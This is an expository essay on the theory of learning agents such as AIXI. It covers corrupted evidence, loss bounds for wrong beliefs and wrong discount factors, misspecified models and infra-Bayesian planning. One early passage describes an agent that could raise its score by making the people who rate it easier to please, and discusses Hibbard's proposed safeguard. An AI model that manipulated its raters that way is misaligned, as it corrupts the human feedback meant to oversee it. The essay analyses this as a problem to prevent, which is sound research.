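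The evidence may also be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues show that it helps if the agent can learn about a state from elsewhere, for instance from stories or a supervisor's evaluation. In the rooms example, the robot would hear about each room while in others. If at most $q$ rooms distort what it hears, a majority vote among reports from more than $2q$ rooms gives the correct answer, so five reports are enough when two rooms are corrupt. One report from a room known to be safe is also enough. The agent's average loss then goes to zero, provided it can always get from any room to any other. The result applies better to faulty sensors than to a supervisor with a consistent bias, who would give the same false report in every room.

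An agent that learns from people may also change them. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes an agent that simulates people to predict how they would rate a given history. If the agent uses people's future values, it can raise its score by making them easier to please, but if it always uses their values from one fixed time, it cannot follow changes in what they want. Hibbard's solution uses current values but gives a score of 0 to any action that makes people rate the same events more highly. For example, an action scores 0 if people would have rated a certain week at 0.6 before it and rate the same week at 0.8 afterwards. Weaker versions of the rule use the average change or the trend over time.

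The rule would also penalise an agent that taught people to enjoy music, since they would then rate the same concerts more highly. It scores only past actions, so the agent has to generalise to future ones. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent will generalise correctly, and suggests estimating the probability that it will. Such an agent can have the right utility function and still do harm if it is wrong about what people value.

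## What do inaccurate beliefs cost?

An agent can have the right goal and still lose reward because it expects the wrong consequences from its actions. Tětek and colleagues measure how wrong a belief is by total variation distance, the largest error in the probability it assigns to any set of percepts. If a coin is fair and the agent gives heads a probability of 0.51, the distance is 0.01. With more than two outcomes, the distance can be larger than the error for any single one. Suppose an agent gives each of the faces 1, 2 and 3 of a fair die a probability 0.01 too high, and each of the other faces a probability 0.01 too low. The distance is then 0.03, because the agent overestimates the probability of the set {1, 2, 3} by 0.03.

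Assume that the agent's utility function and discount factor are correct, and that $\gamma = 0.99$, so that the attainable value is 100.

### How errors compound

An error in the utility function distorts one score at a time, but an error about the next percept can distort every later score because it may put the agent in a future quite different from the one it expected.

We can see how fast this happens by tossing the real coin and the believed coin with the same random number between 0 and 1. The real coin lands heads if the number is below 0.50, and the believed coin if it is below 0.51. They land differently only if the number falls between 0.50 and 0.51, which has a probability of 0.01. This construction is called a coupling. For any two distributions at distance ε, a coupling can draw an outcome from each so that the outcomes differ with a probability of only ε.

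We fix a policy and couple the agent's belief with the truth at every step. If the expected and real histories match so far, they also match at the next step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. They therefore match for all $t$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, so the distance between the two distributions over histories is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 1% after one step, 63% after 100 steps and 99% after 459.

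Each score lies between 0 and 1, so its expected value can be off by no more than this distance. Adding up the discounted errors gives the most by which the agent can misjudge a policy:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

A perfect optimiser loses at most twice as much, so the bound is

$$f_{\text{bel}}(\varepsilon,\gamma) = \frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)} = \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon)}.$$

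The sum starts at $t=0$ because the first score belongs to the present history, which the agent already knows. Tětek and colleagues define value this way, but in their proof they start the sum at $t=1$ and omit a factor of $1/\gamma$. If the first score comes only after the next percept, as AIXI's rewards do, the correct bound is larger by a factor of $1/\gamma$, or 1% here.

When ε is much smaller than $1-\gamma$, the bound is close to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, so it grows with the square of the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. The bound for an inaccurate utility function grows only in proportion to the horizon.

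| Error ε per step | Bound on the loss | Approximation for small ε | Bound for a utility error of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 18.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 198 | 2 |

An error of 0.01 leaves no guarantee at all. Every policy gets the same first score, so no policy can lose more than 99, and a bound of 99.5 rules nothing out. In general, the guarantee runs out when ε is about as large as $1-\gamma$, because the expected and real histories may then part ways within the time the agent plans for. (Planning over a shorter time therefore makes the agent less sensitive to such errors.)

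Tětek and colleagues give an example that comes within a factor of 2 of the bound. An agent gets 1 per step until the first bad percept and 0 from then on. A safe action never leads to a bad percept, while a risky one does so with probability $2\varepsilon$. The agent gives both a probability of ε, so it may take the risky action every time. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it loses 66.4 out of 100. In general, its loss is

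$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-2\varepsilon)},$$

which is at least half of $f_{\text{bel}}$. The printed proof has this inequality the wrong way round, with the example losing at most half of the bound, which would not show that the bound is tight.

Errors can still lead to losses when they are random. In a similar example, each probability the agent believes is randomly too high or too low by ε, and the agent still takes the risky action at least an eighth of the time on average. If the risky action now fails with probability 0.01, the expected loss is at least 11.

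### Which errors are dangerous?

The limit $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$ is often far above the actual distance between two distributions over sequences. For 100 tosses of the fair coin and of the coin with a 0.51 chance of heads, the limit is 63%, but the actual distance is about 8%, since a few extra heads are hard to tell from luck. The distance does reach the limit when a machine never breaks down and an agent expects a breakdown with probability 0.01 per step. The error per step is the same as with the coins, but the distance after 100 steps is 63%.

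The Hellinger distance distinguishes these cases. For two distributions $p$ and $q$, its square is $1-\sum_x\sqrt{p(x)q(x)}$, which is 0.00005 for the coins and 0.005 for the machine. The squared distance over many steps is at most the sum of the squared distances for each step, and total variation distance is at most $\sqrt2$ times the Hellinger distance. The total variation distance over 100 tosses is therefore at most $\sqrt{2\times 100\times 0.00005}$, or 10%. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) uses the Hellinger distance, together with the variance of the rewards, to prove guarantees for learned models that hardly depend on the horizon.

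The damaging mistake is therefore to be wrong by a large factor about the probability of something rare and irreversible. An agent with a small relative error can't make this mistake, because the ratio of its believed probability to the correct one is limited. Tětek and colleagues claim that their bound is nearly tight for relative errors too, but their example violates their own definition, since the risky action fails about twice as often as the agent thinks. If the ratio condition holds for every percept, Pinsker's inequality limits the distance after $t$ steps to $\varepsilon\sqrt{t}/2$. An agent with a relative error of 0.01 then loses at most about 9, whereas the agent in their example loses 66.

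### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning has a much older result of this kind, the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. It applies to worlds with a finite number of states, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. If a model's probabilities and rewards are close enough to the real ones, every policy has nearly the same value in the model as in the world.

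Kearns and Singh's proof also relies on the difference between absolute and relative error. They first set aside all paths that contain a very improbable transition, because such paths contribute little to the value. On the remaining paths, every transition is probable enough that a small absolute error is also a small relative error, so the estimated probability of a whole path is nearly right.

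Their lemma demands an accuracy of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{N\,T\,G}\right)^2$$

for each transition probability, where ε is now the permitted error in value, $N$ the number of states, $T$ the planning horizon and $G$ the largest possible return. With 10 states and $\gamma = 0.99$, a misjudgement of at most 1 requires errors of about $2\times 10^{-13}$, ignoring a constant factor. The coupling argument shows that $2\times 10^{-5}$ is enough. Kearns and Singh could afford to be wasteful, since they wanted to show only that the amount of data an agent needs is a polynomial in $N$, $T$ and similar quantities.

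Later textbooks and papers use a simpler version, which bounds the misjudgement by $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where ε is the total variation distance per step. This is half of the small-error approximation in the table. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) explains why this bound fails for larger errors. The bound's proof adds a new error of ε at every step, as though all the probability were still in the right place. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this would put 200% of the probability in the wrong place after 200 steps.

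Lobel and Parr track the overlap of the two distributions instead. At least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the overlap remains after each step, which leads to the same formula that Tětek and colleagues had published in 2020, apparently independently. Lobel and Parr also prove that no smaller bound on the misjudgement is possible. In their example, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model gives the agent a probability $\varepsilon$ of moving to a worthless state at each step. The error has the same effect as replacing the discount factor $\gamma$ with $\gamma(1-\varepsilon)$.

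If the model also gets each reward wrong by up to $\varepsilon_R$, they bound the misjudgement by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

This is less than the sum of the two separate bounds, because scoring the right history wrongly does no further harm when the agent already expects the wrong one.

Even the sharp version can be misleading for physical systems. If a thermometer is certain to show 21.5 degrees and a model predicts 21.4 with certainty, the total variation distance is at its maximum of 1, although the mistake may not matter. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) therefore measures errors as distances between states. It considers deterministic worlds in which the distance between two states is multiplied by at most $L$ per step, including the effect of the policy's reaction. If $\gamma L$ is less than 1, the misjudgement due to the dynamics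 model is at most proportional to $1/((1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L))$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 0.5$, this factor is 198, compared with 10,000 for $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, because the effect of earlier errors on the state at least halves with each step. If $\gamma L$ is 1 or more, the result gives no guarantee.

Experiments with learned models show both patterns. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested several models on simulated physical tasks over increasing numbers of steps. One model, MoSim, had relatively low error over few steps, but its error grew exponentially as the number of steps increased. The errors of three other models grew much less. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell, probably because the object came to rest. A model's one-step accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead an agent can plan with it.

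### Does AIXI meet the condition?

The bound requires an error of at most ε after every history and action. AIXI fails this requirement on improbable histories. Its predictions do converge to the truth on the histories it actually reaches, and a defender might argue that only those should count, but the guarantee is slow to take effect. If the shortest description of the environment is 100 bits long, Solomonoff's bound allows the probability AIXI assigns to a given percept to be off by more than 0.0001 at up to 7 billion steps on average.

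AIXI's predictions become accurate on the path it follows, which makes it right about its own policy but not necessarily about a better policy that would lead elsewhere. This follows from the simulation lemma, which a lecture by Jamieson gives as an exact identity. The error in a policy's estimated value is a discounted sum of one-step prediction errors, each weighted by the value of what follows, and the sum includes only situations to which the policy leads.

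*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version of the lemma. It replaces the largest error anywhere with the error on the data the agent has collected, and adds a term for how much the evaluated policy differs from the one that collected the data. For AIXI, the error on collected data shrinks, but the term for the difference between policies can stay large forever. With the dogmatic prior, for example, AIXI keeps expecting to be punished if it departs from its current policy, even though no punishment would follow.

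Kearns and Singh's own algorithm avoids the problem. It counts a state as known only after trying every action there often enough, and it then makes two plans. The first collects as much reward as possible, assuming that unknown states give none, and the second tries to reach an unknown state. Kearns and Singh prove that either the first plan is nearly optimal or the second has a good chance of success. Each success adds data about an unknown state, and the number of states is finite, so exploration eventually ends. AIXI can't count visits this way because it treats the whole history as its state, and no history occurs twice.

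### Agents smaller than their world

AIXI's hypotheses include the true one if its environment is computable, but a real agent's usually don't, because the world contains far more than the agent can represent in its limited memory. Researchers on continual learning, the study of agents that never stop learning, call this the big world hypothesis.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, turn that hypothesis into a theorem by making the agent part of the environment's own computation. One of their example environments is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any program, including an agent that occupies a finite region. However large that region is, the agent sees only part of the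 environment, which has infinitely many states.

A small memory is enough to violate the condition behind $f_{\text{bel}}$. Suppose an environment shows 21 random bits and then repeats them, and the agent has 20 bits of memory. There are twice as many sequences as memory states, so two different sequences must leave the agent in the same state. When the repetition reaches the first bit where these sequences differ, the agent makes the same prediction for both, so however long it has trained, it is off by at least 0.5 in at least one of them.

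An agent that can't represent the truth may do better by continually adjusting a rough model to what is happening now than by settling on a fixed one. Lewandowski and colleagues define an objective called interactivity, which measures how well an agent keeps producing new behaviour that it can predict from its experience. By this measure, an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. This is partly because the objective is designed to reward continual adaptation, so the result doesn't show that stopping is suboptimal for an agent with an ordinary goal. In their experiments, deep nonlinear networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew.

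### Where wrong beliefs settle

What does Bayes' rule do when every hypothesis is false? With data that don't depend on the agent, the weight tends to gather on the hypothesis that fits best, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth $p$ to the hypothesis $q$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

But an agent's actions determine which data it gets, so which belief fits the data best may depend on how it acts. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines a stable outcome in which the agent's strategy is optimal given its belief, and its belief is the best fit to the data that this strategy produces.

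Suppose the agent has only two hypotheses about a box with two levers, and neither is true.

| | Left pays with probability | Right pays with probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-left hypothesis | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Pro-right hypothesis | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If the agent keeps pulling left, the pro-left hypothesis has a divergence of 0.02 and the pro-right hypothesis 0.22, so the agent comes to believe the pro-left hypothesis and goes on pulling left. If it keeps pulling right, the divergences are 0.53 and 0.03, so it comes to believe the pro-right hypothesis and goes on pulling right. Both outcomes are Berk-Nash equilibria, but in the first the agent loses 0.3 per round, or 30 of the attainable 100.

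In the first equilibrium, the agent expects 0.6 per round from the left lever and gets 0.5 forever. It never learns the value of the lever it pulls, whereas AIXI does, though AIXI may be wrong about the levers it doesn't pull. Trying the other lever can also do harm, because if an agent that has settled on the right lever tried the left one, the results would on average favour the pro-left hypothesis. Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, extend the theory to worlds in which actions change the state, and find that difficulties arise there because experimentation can have negative value.

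An agent's beliefs may never settle. In the earlier box whose left lever alternated between 1 and 0, the weights of the two hypotheses went up and down forever. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) shows that the long-run outcome can be a stable distribution over beliefs instead of a single belief. It also describes earlier work on overconfident agents, whose actions generate data that reinforce their mistakes. For example, a manager who overrates her ability may blame her team for poor results and delegate less, which worsens the results and makes the team look even weaker. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives an example in which no equilibrium exists because the state never settles into a stable long-run pattern.

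Over an unlimited time, even a tiny error can prevent learning. In *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026), people choose between actions 0 and 1 in turn, each with some private information about which is right. A predecessor who chose 1 is visible with probability $1-\delta$, and one who chose 0 is never visible. If people know this, their choices become reliably correct in the long run. If they believe that a choice of 1 is always visible, they count every predecessor they can't see as a 0, and learning fails however small $\delta$ is. This is consistent with the bound on the loss, because that bound depends on discounting. Without discounting, $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$ approaches 1 as $t$ grows, for any positive $\varepsilon$.

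An agent that follows Bayes' rule may not notice that all its hypotheses are false. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) studies a different updating rule, under which an agent can settle on a mixture of hypotheses. In the lever box, an agent that gave weight 3/4 to the pro-left hypothesis and 1/4 to the pro-right one would predict the left lever's payments exactly, since $0.75\times 0.6 + 0.25\times 0.2 = 0.5$. Under this rule, if the agent's belief never concentrates on one hypothesis, the truth is not among them. But better predictions don't guarantee better choices, since with these weights the agent expects only 0.4 from the right lever and would still pull left.

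### The grain-of-truth problem

Other learning agents are especially hard to include among an agent's hypotheses. Suppose two players repeatedly play matching pennies, in which one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Each player assumes that the other plays heads with a fixed but unknown probability, and makes the choice that does best against the frequencies so far. Both assumptions are false, because each player's choices depend on what the other has done.

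The observed frequencies approach one half, so each player comes to give heads a probability of about 0.5. But each player follows a deterministic rule, and anyone who knew that rule could predict every move and win every round. The two players each win only about half of the rounds, so they lose half of the attainable value, and their beliefs are off by about 0.5 at every step.

The grain-of-truth condition would prevent this. It requires each player to give the others' actual strategies some positive weight from the start. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that the players' predictions then converge even though they all keep learning. In theory, reflective oracles make it possible to meet this condition for a large class of strategies.

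Even with a grain of truth, each player may hold a false belief about how the other would react to a move that nobody makes. For example, a firm may keep its prices high forever because it expects a price cut to start a price war, even though its rival would never start one. The firm's predictions are correct in every round, but they provide no evidence about how its rival would react to a cut, because the firm never makes one.

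### Planning for the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began to develop infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a theory for agents whose hypotheses can't include a full description of the truth. A hypothesis in this theory is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It can say that the left lever pays in every odd round and leave everything else open. The agent assigns no probabilities within the set, and it chooses the policy with the best worst case:

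$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{H}}\, V^{\pi}_{\nu},$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set. Economists have long studied rules of this kind for choice under ambiguity, and the Choquet integral treats AIXI's missing probability in a similar way.

In the box with the alternating left lever, the right lever always gives 0.6, but the Bayesian agent with two false hypotheses averaged only 0.3 per round. Suppose another agent believes only that the left lever's chance of paying is between 0.1 and 0.9 and may change each round. If it chooses by the worst case, which is 0.1 for left, it always pulls right and gets 0.6, twice the Bayesian agent's average. If it instead believed that left pays in odd rounds, and had no hypothesis about even rounds, it would pull left in odd rounds and right in even ones, averaging 0.8.

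Learning is more complicated with a set of distributions than with ordinary probabilities. If the agent only applied Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set, it might later abandon a plan that was best at the start. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by also keeping track of the reward expected under each distribution in the futures that did not happen. Under certain conditions, which exclude traps, an agent whose environment fits one of its hypotheses eventually does at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees.

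One can also apply the worst-case rule to the belief errors with which this discussion began. Let the set contain every belief whose error relative to the agent's own is at most ε after each history. Any two beliefs in the set are then at most $2\varepsilon$ apart at each step, and the agent's loss is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-2\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, caution lowers the guaranteed maximum loss from 99.5 to 66.4. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the maximum falls only from 1.96 to 1.94, so caution makes hardly any difference when the errors are small.

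The agent's designers still have to choose the set. If it is narrow, it may exclude the true environment, as a list of ordinary hypotheses may. A wide set makes the agent too cautious. If the set includes even one environment in which pulling the left lever ends all rewards, the worst-case reward for pulling it is 0, however improbable that environment is, and the agent will prefer any lever that guarantees more.

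## What does a wrong discount rate cost?

AIXI's definition leaves the discount factor $\gamma$ to whoever specifies the agent. Because $\gamma$ is part of the agent's goal rather than a belief, nothing the agent observes can be evidence for or against it. An AIXI with $\gamma = 0.9$ is therefore as ideal as one with $\gamma = 0.99$, although the two may act very differently in the same world.

### How far ahead does an agent look?

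Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, measures an agent's farsightedness by its effective horizon, the number of steps that contain half of the weight still to come. If $\gamma_i$ is the weight of the reward at step $i$, and $\Gamma_k = \gamma_k + \gamma_{k+1} + \cdots$ is the total weight from step $k$ on, the effective horizon at step $k$ is

$$h_k = \min\{h \geq 0 : \Gamma_{k+h} \leq \tfrac12 \Gamma_k\}.$$

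The choice of one half is only a convention. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of AIXI and related agents, uses a more general horizon that contains a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the weight, for any $\varepsilon$.

With a constant discount factor $\gamma$, the effective horizon is $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$ at every age, but other discount weights can make it shrink or grow as the agent gets older.

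| Weight of the reward at step $i$ | Horizon at step 100 | Horizon at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 up to step 2,000, then 0 | 951 | 501 |
| $0.99^i$ | 69 | 69 |
| $1/(i(i+1))$ | 100 | 1,000 |
| $1/(i \ln^2 i)$ | about 10,000 | about 1,000,000 |

Hutter objects to a constant horizon because some task will always need a longer one. Five moves are enough for tic-tac-toe but far too few for chess. He prefers the weights $1/(i(i+1))$, which make the horizon equal to the agent's age, so nobody has to fix a time scale in advance. He remarks that people of age $k$ don't usually plan more than the next $k$ years either. Someone still has to choose the ratio of horizon to age, though. With the weights $i^{-1-c}$, the horizon is about three times the age for $c = 1/2$ and less than half of it for $c = 2$.

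### Plans that the agent later drops

Some discount weights make an agent change its mind without learning anything new. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) mention in *Time Consistent Discounting* that many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but reverse their preference when the 30 days are over. Hyperbolic discounting has this effect. If a reward $n$ days away has weight $1/(1+n)$, the larger sum is at first worth 3.4 and the smaller one 3.2. Thirty days later, they are worth 55 and 100.

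An agent is time-consistent if, in every environment, the plan it considers best today is still best under the weights it uses later. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds exactly when the agent's weights at any age are proportional to its starting weights over all the steps still ahead. Suppose the weights depend only on the delay, with $d_0$ for a reward now, $d_1$ for the next step, and so on. After one step, rewards at delays 1 and 2 will be at delays 0 and 1, so consistency requires $d_2/d_1 = d_1/d_0$. The same argument applies to every later pair, so each weight must be the same fraction of the one before. The economist Robert Strotz had already singled out this kind of discounting, by a constant factor, in 1955. Weights that depend on the date instead of the delay, such as $1/(i(i+1))$ for date $i$ or those given by a fixed lifetime, are always consistent.

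Inconsistent discounting can leave an agent with no reward at all. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a single reward, which is worth $t/(t+1)$ if collected in round $t$. The agent cares only about the present round and the next one. In round 1 it could have 1/2 now or 2/3 in round 2, so it waits. In round 2 it could have 2/3 now or 3/4 in round 3, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and never collects the reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it would collect 3/4 in round 3. Programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead in games like chess have the same defect, but Lattimore and Hutter note that it rarely seems to do serious harm there, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way.

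The waiting agent would do better if it foresaw its own behaviour. It can treat its later selves as other players and choose the best reply to what they will do. If it expects to wait in round 3, it takes the 2/3 in round 2. Exactly two arrangements are stable. The agent is ready to collect either in every odd round, which yields 1/2, or in every even round, which yields 2/3. Foresight doesn't settle which arrangement the agent will follow, and Lattimore and Hutter see this as a further reason to use consistent weights.

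An agent loses little if its discount weights change only slightly as it ages. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss, measured by the agent's first weights, by adding up the differences between the weights it uses at successive ages. For example, an agent might discount by 0.99 per step but ignore everything beyond a fixed number of steps. If it looks 459 steps ahead, it loses at most about 2 by changing its plans. If it looks only 69 steps ahead, the bound is 50, the most this agent could attain by its first weights.

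### When is a discount rate wrong?

An impatient agent with a constant discount factor keeps to its plans, so looking for inconsistency won't reveal that the factor is wrong. Judging it wrong requires a standard from outside the agent. Tětek and colleagues use the designers' own discount factor, $\gamma^*$. Designers might care about the next thousand steps and still build an agent that plans for fifty, because planning for a thousand takes too much computation.

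We can also judge a discount factor by reading $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the agent dies at each step, which Lattimore and Hutter mention as a philosophical justification for a constant discount factor. On this reading, $\gamma$ can be factually wrong. An agent with $\gamma = 0.98$ assumes a 2% risk of death per step. If the actual risk is 1%, the agent overestimates the danger, and data on how long such agents survive could correct its estimate.

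The discount factor can matter even in the long run. Hutter proves that if the average reward so far and the discounted value of the future, as a fraction of the attainable value, both converge, they converge to the same number, for all discount weights that never increase. But they may not both converge. Suppose the rewards are one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average goes to 1/2, but with a constant $\gamma$ the runs eventually become much longer than the agent's horizon, so the discounted value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1. The theorem also compares two ways of scoring the same rewards, whereas agents with different discount factors may act differently and receive different rewards.

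### The worst case for an impatient agent

Suppose the correct discount factor is $\gamma^*$ and the agent plans perfectly with a smaller $\gamma$. Its utility function and belief are correct. Let $\Delta_t$ be the expected utility at step $t$ under the ideal policy minus the expected utility at that step under the agent's policy, so that each $\Delta_t$ lies between −1 and 1. The agent likes its own policy at least as much as the ideal one, which means that

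$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\Delta_t \leq 0, \qquad\text{and its loss is}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (\gamma^*)^{t-1}\Delta_t.$$

To find the largest possible loss, suppose we raise $\Delta_j$ at a late step $j$ by a small amount $\delta$ and lower $\Delta_i$ at an earlier step $i$ by $\gamma^{j-i}\delta$. The two changes cancel under the agent's weights, but the later step counts for more under the correct weights, so the loss grows. We can repeat this until $\Delta_t$ is −1 up to some step $k$ and 1 from then on. In the worst case, the agent takes full utility for $k$ steps and none after that, when it could have had none for $k$ steps and full utility afterwards.

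The loss is largest for the smallest $k$ at which the agent still accepts this exchange. That is the point where $\gamma^k = 1/2$, so

$$k = -\frac{1}{\log_2\gamma},$$

which is the agent's effective horizon. If we ignore that $k$ has to be a whole number, the bound is

$$f_{\text{disc}}(\gamma,\gamma^*) \approx \frac{2(\gamma^*)^k - 1}{1-\gamma^*}.$$

Tětek and colleagues also give an exact formula for whole steps, which hardly differs from this one. The short formula printed in their paper omits the minus sign in the exponent. Without that sign, it would allow a loss of 182 for $\gamma^* = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.98$, which is more than the attainable value of 100.

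Suppose a farmer can either fell an orchard and sell the wood, which brings in 1 a year for 35 years and nothing afterwards, or replant it, which brings in nothing for 35 years and 1 a year from then on. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.98$, felling is worth 25.3 and replanting 24.7, so she fells the trees. With the correct factor of 0.99, felling is worth 29.7 and replanting 70.3, so the decision costs her 40.7.

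The table shows the bound for several discount factors when $\gamma^* = 0.99$, which has an effective horizon of 69 steps.

| Agent's discount factor | Effective horizon $k$ | Largest loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.989 | 62.7 | 6.5 |
| 0.98 | 34.3 | 41.7 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 74.6 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 87.2 |

These losses look large for such small differences in $\gamma$, but the discount factor is a misleading scale. If $k^*$ is the correct effective horizon, $(\gamma^*)^k$ equals $2^{-k/k^*}$, so the largest loss as a share of the attainable value is

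$$2^{\,1-k/k^*} - 1.$$

How much value an agent can lose depends only on the ratio of its horizon to the correct one. An agent that looks half as far ahead as it should can lose 41% of the attainable value, and one that looks a tenth as far can lose 87%.

Tětek and colleagues note that the same method covers agents that are too patient. An agent that looks twice as far ahead as it should can lose half the attainable value, because it may give up good years for a distant future that hardly counts.

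Impatience does less damage than the general bound for wrong beliefs suggests. Planning with a discount factor of 0.98 instead of 0.99 has the same effect on the agent's estimates as believing in an extra 1% risk, at every step, that all utility will end. The general bound on the loss from a belief error of this size is 100, but the impatient agent can lose at most 42. This is because it overestimates the risk equally for every action, while an agent with wrong beliefs may underestimate it for one action and overestimate it for another.

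### When a shorter horizon helps

An agent whose beliefs are also inaccurate may benefit from planning less far ahead. For small errors, halving the horizon cuts the bound on the loss from wrong beliefs to about a quarter.

Suppose an agent can either receive a certain reward of 0.3 per step or start a project that gives no reward for 50 steps and 1 per step after that. The agent is practically certain that the project will succeed, but the project actually has a 0.02 probability of failing at each of the 50 steps, and if it fails it never gives any reward. With the correct discount factor of 0.99, the agent values the project at 60 and the safe option at 30, so it chooses the project. The project's true value is 22, so the agent loses 8. With a discount factor of 0.97, the agent would value the project at 7.3 and the safe option at 10. It would choose the safe option and lose nothing, because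 its heavier discounting happens to offset its overconfidence.

We can see when this works in general by adding the bound for inaccurate beliefs to the bound for impatience, as Tětek and colleagues do. The correct discount factor is again 0.99.

| Belief error per step | Bound when planning with 0.99 | Belief term with 0.98 | Impatience term with 0.98 | Sum with 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 74.6 |
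| 0.001 | 18.0 | 4.7 | 41.7 | 46.3 |

Planning with 0.98 improves the guarantee for the larger error but makes it much worse for the smaller one. The sums are slightly too low because the combined bound uses the agent's own discount factor to measure the loss from wrong beliefs. Solving for the worst case with the correct factor throughout raises them to 82 and 48. The two discount factors then give the same guarantee at an error of about 0.005 per step.

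A guarantee of losing at most 82 out of 100 is still poor. The bounds only compare worst cases, so they can't show how much an agent gains from a shorter horizon on an ordinary task.

### Tetris with a horizon of five pieces

In experiments the gain can be much larger. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer (2008) trained an agent to play Tetris by estimating the value of each position with a simple formula and improving these estimates step by step. Every line counts equally whenever the player clears it, so the correct discount factor is 1. With this factor the agent cleared about 4,000 lines per game. With factors between 0.84 and 0.88, which give an effective horizon of only four or five pieces, it cleared a little over 20,000. The best earlier results with methods of this kind were about 6,000.

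The agent knew the rules of Tetris exactly, so the lower discount factor didn't protect it from a wrong model of the game. It protected the agent from errors in its value estimates. Petrik and Scherrer split the loss accordingly into a discount error and an approximation error. If the agent plans with $\beta$ instead of $\gamma$ and no reward exceeds 1, the discount error is at most

$$\frac{\gamma-\beta}{(1-\beta)(1-\gamma)},$$

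which is simply the difference between the two attainable values. For 0.99 and 0.98 it is 50, slightly weaker than the bound of 41.7. The standard bound on the approximation error grows with the cube of $1/(1-\beta)$ if each estimate is off by a fixed fraction of the attainable value. In one of their examples, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a fraction of 1%, the sum of the two bounds is lowest when $\beta$ is about 0.8.

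Petrik and Scherrer don't consider this a sufficient explanation, because the bound on the approximation error is very loose. In a small example with a discount factor of 0.999, it is 1,000 times the true error. Their second explanation is that rewards in Tetris are rare, while errors in the estimates can occur at every step, so a lower discount factor reduces the errors more than it distorts the rewards. A board is ten squares wide and each piece has four squares, so clearing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average. Even this argument predicts an improvement only if the estimates are very poor. Assuming the correct factor is 0.99, the estimates have to be off by at least 40% of the attainable value, while always guessing the middle value would be off by at most 50%. Petrik and Scherrer recommend finding a good discount factor by trial, with the theory as a rough guide.

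### Learned models

An agent that learns its model from data can exploit accidents in the data more easily when its horizon is long. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a bound that Jiang and colleagues proved in 2015 for an agent that knows the rewards and estimates each transition from $n$ samples. The bound depends on how many policies could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. When $\gamma = 0$, the only such policy, barring ties, is to take the largest immediate reward, so mistakes about the transitions can't mislead the agent. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies become candidates, and a chance pattern in the data is more likely to make a bad one look best.

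Jiang and colleagues left open how fast the number of candidates grows with the discount factor. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* finds that it seems to grow gradually. A sudden jump would have made the discount factor a crude control. In experiments, intermediate discount factors worked best, and the best value rose as the model became more accurate.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned model on a navigation task. The version with the smallest one-step error was the worst of the three for planning over many steps. Success also varied with the distance to the goal, from 12% to 54% under one computing budget and from 14% to 80% under another. The versions differed in how much of the past they took into account as well as in accuracy, and three versions are too few to separate the two effects.

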